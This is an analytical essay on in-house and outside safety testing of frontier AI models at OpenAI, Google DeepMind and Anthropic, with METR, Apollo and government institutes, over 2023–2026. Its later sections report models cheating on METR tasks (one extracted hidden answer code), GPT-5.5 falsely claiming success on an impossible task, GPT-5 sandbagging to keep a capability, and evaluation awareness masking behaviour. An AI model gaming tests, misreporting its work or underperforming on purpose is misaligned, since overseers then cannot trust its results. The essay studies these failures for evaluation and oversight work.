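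OpenAI then seems to have had no head of preparedness for most of a year. In December 2025, it advertised the post at $555,000 a year plus equity. Rogelberg (2025), in *OpenAI is hiring a 'head of preparedness' with a $550,000 salary*, quotes Altman as saying that the company had a strong foundation for measuring what its models could do but needed a more nuanced understanding of how people could abuse them. On 3 February 2026, Altman announced that Dylan Scandinaro would take the job. Tang reported in *OpenAI fills safety job listed at US$555,000 with Anthropic hire* that Scandinaro came from a safety team at Anthropic. Later in 2026, OpenAI was reported to have broken up the team.

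None of this proves that OpenAI's tests got worse. Several teams may do the work better than one, and The Decoder's *OpenAI hires Anthropic's Dylan Scandinaro to lead AI safety* noted that by early 2026 the company was willing to give its own coding model a "high" rating for cyber risk. But for long stretches nobody outside OpenAI could have named the person responsible for the tests, and apparently it was not much easier for people inside. One former employee told a journalist in 2025 that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises, or who was working on them.

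### Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety team

Google DeepMind gave the work to part of an existing research group. According to *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024), half of the group researched how to make advanced AI behave as intended. The other half, called Frontier Safety, ran dangerous-capability evaluations and wrote the company's safety framework. Anca Dragan, Rohin Shah, Allan Dafoe and Dave Orr led the group, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was its executive sponsor.

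The group grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% in the first part of 2024. When a reader asked how big it was by then, a member said any figure between 30 and 50 was defensible, depending on who was counted. That range includes both halves of the group. No headcount for Frontier Safety alone is public, so the range can't be compared directly with Anthropic's 11 or OpenAI's four.

The team's main early work was *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., March 2024). Shah and colleagues call its set of tests the broadest of its kind published by then, and believe it influenced how other organisations designed theirs. In the paper, the team tested Gemini 1.0. It later reported results for Gemini 1.5 and for Gemma 2, a model that anyone can download. Outsiders could therefore check the Gemma 2 results by running their own tests on the model, which they could not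 do with Claude or GPT-4 without the developer's permission.

Publishing the tests may let later models learn the answers in training. Clark avoids this problem by keeping Anthropic's tests secret, but the same test can't have the benefits of both publication and secrecy.

Google's first Frontier Safety Framework, also from 2024, set capability thresholds, which it called "critical capability levels". It was weaker than the other two companies' frameworks in that it did not specify what Google would do if a model triggered an early warning, only that it would draw up a response plan. Critics complained that the framework included no commitments.

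Shah and colleagues conceded this, but replied that the science was young, that best practice would change, and that what ultimately mattered was whether the company did the work. They had tested Gemini 1.5 and thought the results good enough to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. This is a fair reply to doubts about the competence of Google's testers, but it does less to address doubts about Google's judgement, because without a commitment to hold the company to, outsiders have only the team's confidence to rely on.

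In spring 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which many people considered the most capable model available, and weeks later had still not published a safety report on it. Fortune reported that this broke promises Google had made to the White House and at the Seoul summit. That same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Both companies may well have tested these models thoroughly before release, but outsiders had no way to know at the time.

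Shah and Farquhar (2026) write in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that the second version of Google's framework made it much clearer which safeguards Google expected at each level of capability. That version was also the first framework from any company with a section on misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The third version added harmful manipulation. By then the work had outgrown the original group, and many teams across Google shared it.

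In 2024 the team concentrated on people misusing models, but for its report on Gemini 3 Pro it also drew on tests of stealth (whether a model can act without its overseers noticing) and situational awareness (how well it understands its own circumstances). Shah and Farquhar say the framework helped Google start building safeguards well before it needed them. One example is probes, which detect misuse from a model's internal activity and took a long time to build into Google's products.

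### What the teams could test by 2025

By 2025, the three companies together could test for far more than anyone could in early 2023.

| Risk | Early 2023 | By the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Experts questioned a model and judged its answers | Trials compared novices with and without a model; tests scored models against expert virologists |
| Cyberattacks | Experts tried GPT-4 on hacking tasks | Graded sets of hacking problems; simulated networks of about 50 computers |
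| Acting without supervision | ARC gave GPT-4 tasks while a person did its web browsing | Claude ran a small shop for about a month |
| Escaping oversight | Apollo was planning tests for deception | Google DeepMind tested for stealth and situational awareness |
| Nuclear weapons | OpenAI's outside experts questioned GPT-4 | US government specialists tested Claude in a classified setting |

The most important improvement was the use of comparison groups. An expert who reads a model's answers can judge their accuracy, but not whether a novice would have done just as well with a search engine. In July 2023, Anthropic called measuring how much a model adds beyond a search engine a very important experiment to run repeatedly. By early 2025 it was running such experiments, and the result worried the company enough that it stopped a release.

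The trials were still small, and the participants wrote plans instead of doing laboratory work. The results were also hard to interpret. During the alarm over Claude 3.7 Sonnet, specialists with the full data needed almost a week to decide what it meant. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told the Wall Street Journal that nobody yet had a method for testing such systems safely and effectively.

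Anthropic's in-house testing also depended on outsiders. SecureBio wrote the virology test on which Claude overtook the experts. Carnegie Mellon researchers helped build the simulated networks, the company Sepal AI supplied participants for the weapons-planning trial, and Gryphon Scientific's consultants helped settle the question about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These outsiders had skills that Anthropic's 11 to 15 staff lacked, but their work did not give the public an independent opinion. They worked on parts of Anthropic's tests, and Anthropic decided what the results meant and which to publish.

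Nuclear weapons were an exception, because the knowledge needed to judge a model's answers is largely classified and developers could not get a proper test just by hiring experts. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after America's nuclear weapons, therefore did the red teaming itself, after Anthropic shared what it had learned from testing for other kinds of weapon. Goldman reports that Claude did not reveal sensitive nuclear information, and that Anthropic and the agency later built a tool for detecting dangerous conversations about nuclear weapons.

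## 2024 and 2025: outside testing as a supplement to in-house testing

By autumn 2024, OpenAI's own staff were testing for autonomy, which the company had left to ARC for GPT-4, and outsiders had a smaller role. According to the *o1 system card*, the safety report for a new family of models, OpenAI's staff tested the models for all four kinds of risk in the company's Preparedness Framework, and the Safety Advisory Group rated the models after reviewing the results. METR and Apollo each examined one kind of risk, and OpenAI summarised their findings in a separate part of the card, as a complement to its own.

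Outside testing became the usual supplement to in-house testing. Between August 2024 and November 2025, METR listed nine reports it produced in partnership with a developer, all on models from OpenAI or Anthropic.

### From invitation to publication

An outsider could test an unreleased model only if the developer offered access, so the developer decided who tested which model. METR needed no permission to test models that were already public. It published three reports on such models in the same period, all on DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that anyone can download.

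In November 2025, OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside evaluators in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. The evaluator, called the "Supplier", must keep OpenAI's information, its own work and the terms of the contract confidential. It may publish research if OpenAI first approves the text in writing. OpenAI says it reviews these texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and it has approved reports by METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular.

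The definition of confidential information is broad, covering the outputs of any model, or early version of a model, that OpenAI has not released when the evaluator wants to publish, and anything the evaluator discovered by using it. If an evaluator's tests helped persuade OpenAI to hold a model back, the evaluator would need OpenAI's permission to tell the public why. The evaluator would also need permission to publish findings about a model that OpenAI used only internally. One of the excerpts lifts most of these duties after two years, but by then the information would be of little use. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing these terms, which its evaluators had to keep secret.

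Outside evaluators often received an unfinished version of the model. METR got an early version of o1-preview on 26 August 2024 and a later one on 3 September, and had to finish by 9 September. OpenAI released the model three days later. In February 2025, a week before the release of GPT-4.5, METR received an earlier checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved partway through development. That April, it had access to earlier checkpoints of o3 and the smaller o4-mini for 15 days, according to OpenAI's system card (2025).

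OpenAI's own team did not test the final version of o1-preview either. But it had both the near-final and final models, so it could report where the final one scored slightly higher. An outsider with only an early version has to guess how much the model has improved since.

The time limit mattered a great deal for o1-preview. With a basic harness, the model did worse on METR's tasks than the best public models. After METR spent a little time adapting the harness, o1-preview did about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best public model. Most of the remaining failures also looked fixable. METR therefore said it could not confidently put an upper limit on what the models could do. A company needs such a limit to show that a model is below a danger threshold.

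METR had a similar complaint about o3. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR said that it had relatively little time and used only simple harnesses, and that it expected more effort to produce higher scores. It had about as much time with o1-preview, so short testing time seems to have been a standing problem rather than the result of a sudden cut.

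Evaluators also needed to see the model's reasoning. Models such as o1 and o3 write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and a model that deliberately underperformed might reveal this only there. METR saw no sign of deliberate underperformance in o3's outputs, but warned that the outputs would not necessarily show it. In August 2025, METR could examine GPT-5's reasoning and used an AI system to help review it. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this helped it conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be strategically underperforming.

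OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" for METR about whether the results could be misleading. The answers made METR more confident in its measurements. This was progress, and a sensible way to use two or three weeks. But METR relied on OpenAI's word for what it could not check itself, so anyone who distrusted OpenAI had reason to discount that part of the assessment.

The British and American governments' institutes worked under similar limits. They jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October 2024. UK AISI's *Pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic’s upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a limited period of access, after which the institutes shared their findings with Anthropic. The technical report, by US AISI (2024), came out on 19 November, four weeks after the release, and covered hacking, software and AI development, and how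 well the model's safeguards worked. In their report on o1 that December, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) called their findings preliminary and the assessment partial.

To save time, the British AI Security Institute designed and reviewed its tests and drafted its report before it received a model, leaving only the results and the final prompts to fill in. It planned to start with quick automated tests and move on to slower ones only if the results were worrying. The last step, expert red teaming or human trials, can take several weeks, so an institute with a week's access before release cannot finish the sequence, however well it prepares.

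Outside evaluators did not always publish their findings in time to inform the public about a new model. METR's reports on o1-preview and o3 appeared on the day each model was released. Its report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet appeared on 30 October 2024, four months after Anthropic released the model and eight days after Anthropic replaced it with the upgraded version.

### What each side could do better

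In-house teams could usually search harder for a dangerous capability than outside evaluators could. OpenAI's staff tested the o1 models throughout their development and had versions without the final safety training, which were less likely to refuse dangerous requests. They could also train custom versions to draw out particular abilities. METR believed o1 would have scored higher on its tests with more computing time or a small amount of fine-tuning, and OpenAI's staff had much easier access to both.

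By 2025, OpenAI was sharing some of its in-house teams' advantages with outside evaluators. For GPT-5, it gave evaluators in biology and cybersecurity versions with and without safeguards, and gave several other organisations access to the model's reasoning. Computing power was harder to share. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, OpenAI tested how dangerous a malicious user could make it by fine-tuning it to be as harmful as its staff could manage. OpenAI judged that few outsiders had the equipment and skill to repeat this, so it asked outside evaluators to review its methods and results instead.

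The review took several weeks, and OpenAI changed its fine-tuning process in response. It also published the recommendations it had adopted and its reasons for rejecting others. This was a good use of outsiders who could not have run the experiment, because readers could see where the reviewers and the company disagreed. However, OpenAI was still the only party that had tried to make the model dangerous before release.

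In-house teams can also keep their work secret more easily, which matters when a test involves weapon instructions or an unannounced model. Outside evaluators need secrecy too, partly from the developer, because a company can record the test questions they send to its servers. The tests are then no longer private in the way Shevlane and colleagues recommended. The AI Security Institute therefore wants guarantees that developers will not log its tests, and OpenAI says it offers evaluators an arrangement in which it keeps no data "where needed".

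Outside evaluators were better placed to compare companies' models. METR gave similar tasks to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek and could express the results on one scale, such as the length of task that a model completes half the time. A developer can test a rival's public product, but not its unreleased models or versions without safeguards, and the rival has little reason to accept the results. Working with several companies makes an evaluator's comparisons valuable, but Charnock and colleagues point out that the evaluator might also carry technical knowledge from one company to another, even by accident. Each developer therefore has a reason to limit what the evaluator sees.

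An outside evaluator also has no product to launch. The AI Security Institute lists the freedom to choose which risks to examine among the benefits of independence. A company's staff may want to examine an awkward risk but give priority to the tests their framework requires before the next release. Outsiders have more freedom in principle, but during this period they depended on developers for access to models, and those who wanted to be invited back had some reason to avoid offending the developer.

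Government testers also had classified knowledge, including on subjects other than nuclear weapons. An institute can draw on intelligence about what particular attackers want and what is holding them back, much of which it cannot share with a company. Developers therefore could not fully match government testers' capacity by expanding their in-house teams. The AI Security Institute considers this access to intelligence one of the main things a state evaluator adds.

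### Levels of access

People often described an outside test as "pre-deployment access", which could mean anything from a few days of typing questions to several weeks using a model without safeguards and reading its reasoning. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed more exact terms that describe access by what the evaluator can do with the model, what the developer tells the evaluator about it, and how long the evaluator has.

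They describe access to the model itself with terms from software testing. With black-box access, an evaluator sends the model questions and reads its answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of how the model produces its answers and the ability to fine-tune it. White-box access lets the evaluator inspect and change the model's internal workings. They combine these into three access levels, each including everything in the level before.

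| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the developer discloses | Time before release | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Question the model, including versions that do not refuse; read its reasoning; switch filters on and off | Dangerous topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions; statements about in-house results | At least 20 working days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
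| AL2 | Fine-tune the model on the evaluator's own data; see the probabilities behind its choice of words | Detailed methods of the in-house tests; the settings and tools of the released product | At least 20 working days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Inspect and alter the model's internal workings; examine the filters directly | Full in-house reports and transcripts; a detailed breakdown of the training data | More than 20 working days | Step changes in capability, or when release depends on the result |

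The difference between AL1 and AL2 matters when dangerous answers are rare. Suppose an evaluator asks a model a dangerous question 300 times and never gets a useful answer. A model that answers usefully 1% of the time would still fail all 300 times in about 5% of such tests (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The evaluator can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below 1%, but can't rule out a lower rate, and the public may ask the question far more than 300 times. With AL2 access to the probabilities behind the model's choice of words, the evaluator can calculate how likely a particular dangerous answer is without waiting for it to appear.

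The same probabilities can reveal a model's size and parts of its design, which is one reason developers hesitate to share them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage this risk with measures other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, records of each evaluator's activity, and secure rooms on site. They consider AL2 clearly within developers' reach. As far as they knew, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a model with private weights.

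Many tests did not reach AL1. It requires at least 20 working days, a minimum taken from a European Union code of practice, but METR had 15 days with o3, and the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a week. Extra access of one kind cannot fully make up for a lack of another. An evaluator with only a week won't get through thousands of pages of in-house transcripts, and even complete information about the training data may not reveal a flaw that shows up only in the model's internal workings.

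The levels also do not cover whether the evaluator may publish. Under contract terms like OpenAI's, even an evaluator with AL3 access would need written approval before reporting anything about an unreleased model.

### Is in-house evaluation enough?

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) presents the developers' own view of outside testing. The Forum treats in-house assessment as the main process and divides outsiders' work into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

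The Forum describes three ways for outsiders to confirm in-house work and acknowledges the weaknesses of each. They can repeat a test, which is most useful when a model scores just below a threshold, but this requires a nearly identical model and exact records of the original procedure. They can review the method, for example by asking whether a hacking exercise measures the ability to attack real systems or only to solve puzzles, but this won't catch mistakes made while running the test. Or they can check the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release, but the documents behind it show how safeguards are supposed to work, which may not be how they work under attack.

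According to the Forum, developers bring in outsiders at the "times and depths" most likely to produce useful results, and give them only the minimum information necessary. The Forum also suggests that company staff sufficiently independent of the main testing team could do some open-ended assessments. A second internal team might well notice what the first had missed, but it would not narrow the verification gap.

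*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, had made nearly the opposite case in March 2025. They came from software security, machine learning, law and social science. They argue that arrangements for reporting flaws in general-purpose AI lag far behind those in software security, where researchers routinely find weaknesses in products that nobody hired them to examine.

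Longpre and colleagues want a standard form for reporting flaws and clear rules of conduct for researchers who look for them. They want developers to invite reports on a wide range of problems and to promise not to take legal action against people who search in good faith. They also call for a way to share reports between companies, because a trick that defeats one developer's safeguards often works on another's. An in-house team has fewer people than such a system would have, and it lacks the system's view across companies.

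For dangerous capabilities, though, their remedy comes late, because independent researchers can examine a model only after its public release. The safeguards on the public version also hide much of what it can do. These researchers are unlikely to have the money for a controlled trial with novices, and encouraging large numbers of strangers to attempt biological weapons tests would be a bad idea. If nobody reported a dangerous capability, that would be weak evidence that the model had none, since nobody would know how hard anyone had looked. The Forum is right that the most demanding tests need a few skilled people with access that the developer must provide.

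But the Forum's arrangement depends on the developer's permission at every step, which Longpre and colleagues rightly see as a weakness. A company is unlikely to commission a test for a risk it has overlooked, and one that would rather not know about a risk can invite nobody. A researcher who needs no invitation can get around both problems, at least for flaws that show up in a released product. The two proposals would work better together than either would alone, since they would combine the deeper testing that invited evaluators can do with uninvited researchers' freedom to choose what to test.

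Testing by independent researchers or invited evaluators would do little about a model that a company keeps for its own use. Independent researchers can't access it, and invited evaluators may not be free to report what they find.

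## 2025 to mid-2026: what outside tests added to in-house results

By 2025, developers and outside evaluators had tested enough of the same models that readers could compare their results. The outside evaluators sometimes confirmed what the developer had reported, sometimes corrected it, and sometimes found something the developer had not looked for.

### Scores that anyone can rerun

The simplest check is to repeat a test whose result the developer has already published. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, did this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Developers often quote their scores on it when they launch a model. Epoch AI compared its own score with the published one for the strongest model it had tested from each of eight developers. OpenAI reported 85.7% for GPT-5, and Epoch AI got 84.5%. The two figures were 74.9% and 73.2% for Claude Opus 4.1,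 and 86.4% and 84.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. None of the eight differences was statistically significant.

The comparison could not have detected a small exaggeration. Epoch AI's scores had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 percentage points, so a developer would have had to overstate its result by about 4 to 6 points before the difference became statistically significant. Developers reported seven of the eight scores compared with Epoch AI's (the other, for a Mistral model, came from another evaluator), and six of those seven were higher than Epoch AI's. But the average gap for the seven was only 1.1 points, about the size of its standard error, so it may well be due to chance.

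GPQA is also an easy case. Anyone can rerun it on a released model, so a developer that invented a score would soon be found out. Companies also want high scores on GPQA, whereas a low score is more convenient on a dangerous-capability test, and a team can get one without dishonesty by not trying very hard. Epoch AI's result is good evidence that developers do not make up their numbers, but much weaker evidence that their dangerous-capability scores come close to what a model can do.

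### What the developers' reports left out

Outsiders usually can't rerun a developer's tests of biological-weapons risk, so they depend on the developer's description of them. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM, a reporting standard they had helped to write for chemical and biological tests. STREAM lists what an expert needs to know to judge a result, such as the number of questions, how the developer graded the answers and how well human specialists do. The three reports came out in spring 2025, before the standard existed, and were among the most detailed available.

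For most of the tests, two of the three researchers made separate judgements, then all three settled any disagreements. They also let the companies object before publication. Of the 23 criteria, 16 appeared at least partly in at least one report, but no single report came close to that number. Anthropic's report met at most 11 of 23 criteria for any one test, and Google's at most 5 of 19. OpenAI's met 11 of 20 for one test and 8 of 22 for another.

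Seven criteria appeared in none of the reports. No company gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or clearly stated what results would have changed its conclusion.

Omissions like these can change what a reader concludes. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions from SecureBio, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. o3 appeared no better than its predecessor, o1, as both scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version, in which the model has to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. This outside test showed an improvement in a dangerous capability that OpenAI's test had missed, probably because the easier version no longer distinguished between strong models. OpenAI had said which version it used, and SecureBio had not yet published its recommended method, so this was hardly concealment.

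Google's report compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Google's figures were accurate, but readers could not tell from them that the model was performing at a specialist's level.

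The study measured how well companies described their tests, and a company can describe a good test badly. It also acknowledges that other people might have scored some items differently. When details are too sensitive to publish, it suggests that the developer show them to an independent party, who can then say publicly whether the work followed good practice. That party would need access and a reputation for honesty, but no laboratory or computing budget.

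### A rival as the tester

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and published its findings on its *Alignment Science Blog*. Each company relaxed some of its safeguards for the other. The tests focused more on how the models tend to behave, such as whether they deceive people or help with misuse, than on the most harm they could do.

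OpenAI found that the Claude models did at least as well as o3 at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them. The Claude models were worse than o3 and o4-mini at resisting jailbreaks, and they declined to answer up to 70% of questions designed to catch invented facts. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reports that in Anthropic's tests, o3 behaved most robustly, while GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse. Neither company found a model that seemed seriously misaligned.

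OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's results mostly matched its own research priorities. It also valued some scenarios outside its usual tests, such as those about whistleblowing. OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time the results came out, and it answered several criticisms by pointing to improvements in the new model.

The scores are not strictly comparable. For one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that people had developed step by step to get OpenAI's own models to break their instructions. Nobody had adapted the attacks to Claude's weaknesses, so its good score may overstate its resistance, as OpenAI itself pointed out. OpenAI also reported that in one jailbreak test Claude did as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for the automatic grader's mistakes.

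Whether a rival developer counts as an independent evaluator depends on why independence is needed. A rival has the staff and computing power that most outside evaluators lack, and it has little commercial reason to hide a competitor's failings, though it might exaggerate them. But when two developers test each other's models, each knows the other is about to publish findings too, which gives both a reason to soften their criticism. They may also share an interest in persuading legislators that the industry can check itself.

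For these reasons, a rival's findings are most convincing when they go against its own interest, as when OpenAI reported that Claude followed instructions better than OpenAI's own best model. Rivals' findings provide a second technical opinion from people with different methods, but they are less useful to someone who distrusts the whole industry.

Early in 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and their lawyers discussed formalizing the arrangement in a legally binding agreement to look for dangers in each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. Under the proposed terms, summarized in Chinese in 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, each company would get access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones, and would promise not to keep the other's data. Without access to unreleased models, neither company could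 have warned the public about a rival's model before its release. The companies reached the contract stage but then dropped the deal, according to Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*.

### GPT-5.4 and the problem of cheating

METR's test of GPT-5.4 shows how much a result can depend on work done after the test has finished. The test, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security. METR has estimated how long each task takes a skilled person. It runs the model six times on each task, then fits a curve relating the chance of success to the length of the task. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success.

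In June 2025, METR warned that recent models were increasingly cheating on its tasks. So after runs finish, an AI model and a keyword search flag suspicious ones, and staff look for others by hand. Several people then check the flagged runs and change scores where necessary. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks.

This was the review that cut the GPT-5.4 estimate from about 13 hours to about 6. A simplified version of the curve shows how many runs such a change might involve. Suppose that every doubling of a task's length halves the odds of success. A model with a time horizon of H hours then completes a task of t hours with probability

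H / (H + t)

For an eight-hour task, a time horizon of 13 hours gives a 62% chance of success (13/21), and one of 6 hours gives 43% (6/14). The difference is 19 percentage points, or slightly more than one run in six. On these assumptions, if one run in six on each eight-hour task turned out to be a cheat, and the pattern was similar at other lengths, the time horizon would nearly halve. METR's real curve for GPT-5.4 will have a different slope, but its time horizon is also sensitive to a modest amount of cheating.

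METR was correcting its own first estimate, so the case is not evidence that OpenAI had reported a wrong number. Any team that trusted its automatic scores could make the same error, whether inside or outside a company. A competent in-house team could also carry out the same review.

Independence still matters because the reviewers have to decide what counts as cheating, and a company has a stake in that decision. It can use a higher time horizon to sell a coding model, or a lower one to argue that the model is safe to release. In this case, the outside evaluator's correction made the model look less capable, and so less dangerous.

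### GPT-5.5, tested from both sides

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) presents OpenAI's own results alongside those of five outside evaluators, including the British AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

| Subject | OpenAI's own tests | Outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking simulated networks | Completed 14 of 15 scenarios at least once in 16 attempts (GPT-5.4: 11) | AI Security Institute: completed a 32-step attack in 1 of 10 attempts (GPT-5.4: none) |
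| Other hacking tests | Found promising flaws in well-defended real software, but built no complete working attack | Irregular: solved 7 of 11 long challenges (GPT-5.4: 5) |
| Biology | Beat the median expert on virology questions; fell short of the expert consensus on questions about published lab procedures | SecureBio: beat all its expert scores on knowledge tests; roughly level with other leading models on longer tasks |
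| Dishonesty | Slightly more misconduct than GPT-5.4 in coding work, nearly all of it minor | Apollo: lied about finishing an impossible programming task in 29% of samples (GPT-5.4: 7%) |

The outside testers largely confirmed OpenAI's account of GPT-5.5's hacking ability. They agreed that the model had improved, and nothing they reported contradicts OpenAI's decision to rate it High but not Critical. When CAISI's specialists worked with the model by hand, they saw only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex, an earlier OpenAI coding model.

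Much of the difference between OpenAI's result (success in 14 of 15 scenarios) and the Institute's (success in 1 of 10 attempts) could come from the scoring. OpenAI counted a scenario as passed if the model succeeded at least once in 16 attempts. A model with a one-in-ten chance on each attempt would pass about 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶). OpenAI's rule suits an attacker who can keep trying, while the Institute's success rate is more informative about one who will be caught after a failure or two. The two figures together give readers a better idea of the danger than either does alone.

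The Institute also published its results separately. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, the Institute has 95 smaller hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, and GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated attacks. The first was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, so the Institute could report that the jump in ability was not limited to one company. OpenAI's own tests compared GPT-5.5 only with earlier OpenAI models.

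In one test that went deeper than the outsiders' work, OpenAI had GPT-5.5 spend days looking for flaws in widely used software such as web browsers. The result was OpenAI's main evidence that the model had not reached Critical. None of the outside tests in the system card repeats this experiment, so the public has to rely on OpenAI for the most consequential part of the rating.

In biology, the in-house and outside tests were not fully independent, because SecureBio also wrote the virology questions that OpenAI used. SecureBio had a week to test two unfinished versions of GPT-5.5. It supported OpenAI's decision to treat the model as highly capable, but was unsure whether a determined user could get around the safeguards, and frequent refusals limited one of its tests. CAISI, working with other government agencies, found no broad increase in dangerous ability over a version of GPT-5 that does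 not refuse requests. Outside testers also found weaknesses in GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking. OpenAI then updated those safeguards, but the AI Security Institute could not confirm that the final version worked.

Apollo's test added the most to what OpenAI had found on its own. OpenAI had already noticed that the model sometimes claimed existing work as its own. Apollo gave the model an impossible programming task, and it falsely reported success about four times as often as GPT-5.4 had. The model showed no deception on Apollo's other tests of this kind.

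Apollo also tested for sandbagging, meaning deliberate underperformance. In August 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* described how GPT-5 sometimes sandbagged to avoid losing a capability. GPT-5.5 was the first OpenAI model that did not sandbag on Apollo's set of sandbagging tasks. In the test mentioned earlier, Apollo gave GPT-5.5 a reason to score below 50%, and it scored 99.6%.

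This result is less reassuring because the model showed signs of evaluation awareness in 52% of those samples, compared with 0% of the samples where it had no reason to underperform. The incentive to underperform, which the test requires, probably made the model suspect a test. It may have answered correctly because it guessed that it was being checked.

A rough check of the published figures suggests that the model was honest even when it gave no clear sign of suspecting a test. It got only 0.4% of the answers wrong, so even if all of these came from the 48% of samples without clear signs of recognition, it would have answered more than 99% of that group correctly. But this holds only if the model's written reasoning shows what it has recognised. Forkast reports that Apollo later tested the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and warned that a fall in voiced awareness was "not an unambiguous improvement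 on its own", because the awareness might only have become harder to see.

The problem extends beyond OpenAI's models. In January 2026, Apollo received two early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which showed such strong evaluation awareness that Apollo could not properly assess the model's alignment. Anthropic's system card reports this, and Ivanov drew attention to the passage on the forum LessWrong. It is useful for an outside evaluator to admit that it cannot reach a conclusion, because readers might otherwise take good behaviour in the test at face value.

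In-house teams may be better placed to solve this problem, because they have records of how people use the model. OpenAI took coding sessions by its own staff, cut them off partway through and had GPT-5.5 continue them, with simulated replies from the surrounding software. When OpenAI asked another model to pick the genuine session from pairs of genuine and simulated ones, it was right 52.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A test that looks like ordinary work should give a model less reason to behave unusually well. Outsiders could run such a test only if OpenAI let them see its staff's work.

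### OpenAI's case against weak outside tests

Outside evaluators can also get wrong results from a poor setup. OpenAI argues in its May 2026 guidance that a test with an inadequate harness or budget does not measure the intended ability. GPT-5.5, for example, did better on OpenAI's simulated networks when the harness condensed earlier parts of a long session and kept the relevant information available. An outside evaluator whose harness lacked this feature would have underestimated the model.

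OpenAI adds that the right setup depends on what the evaluator wants to show. To show the most a model can do, the evaluator should use the strongest harness a capable user could plausibly build. To compare models, it should use the same tasks, budget and scoring for each, even if some then perform below their best. OpenAI gives METR's time horizons as a good example of such a comparison. To test safeguards, the evaluator should have the resources of the attacker it has in mind.

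OpenAI now asks outsiders who test its models' capabilities to run at least one baseline with Codex, its own coding tool, and advises them on getting the best performance. It wants their reports to state the budget, harness, number of attempts, and how they checked for cheating and refusals. Where possible, it also wants the average cost of a success, since an attack that works one time in a hundred may still be worth trying if each attempt is cheap.

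This argument is strong, and the AI Security Institute's tests support it, since GPT-5.5 was also still improving at the largest budgets. But it is a reason to give outsiders more time, money and technical help, not to rely on in-house results alone. It also applies to developers' own tests. OpenAI described its GPT-5.5 results as a lower bound, and none of the three companies in the STREAM comparison had fully explained its elicitation.

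OpenAI treats Codex only as a minimum, so outside evaluators can try something better and are less likely to overlook the same things the company does.

### When the outsider needs the developer's numbers

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol had several advantages that earlier outside tests had lacked. OpenAI provided the final version of the model, a version without safeguards, the model's full reasoning and a guide to setting up Codex. METR (2026) still could not produce a reliable time horizon, because it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with its standard harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

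| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these measurements robust, and it considers its current tasks unreliable for anything above 16 hours. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of others and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for speeding up AI research. METR could not determine this from its own test, so it relied on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared.

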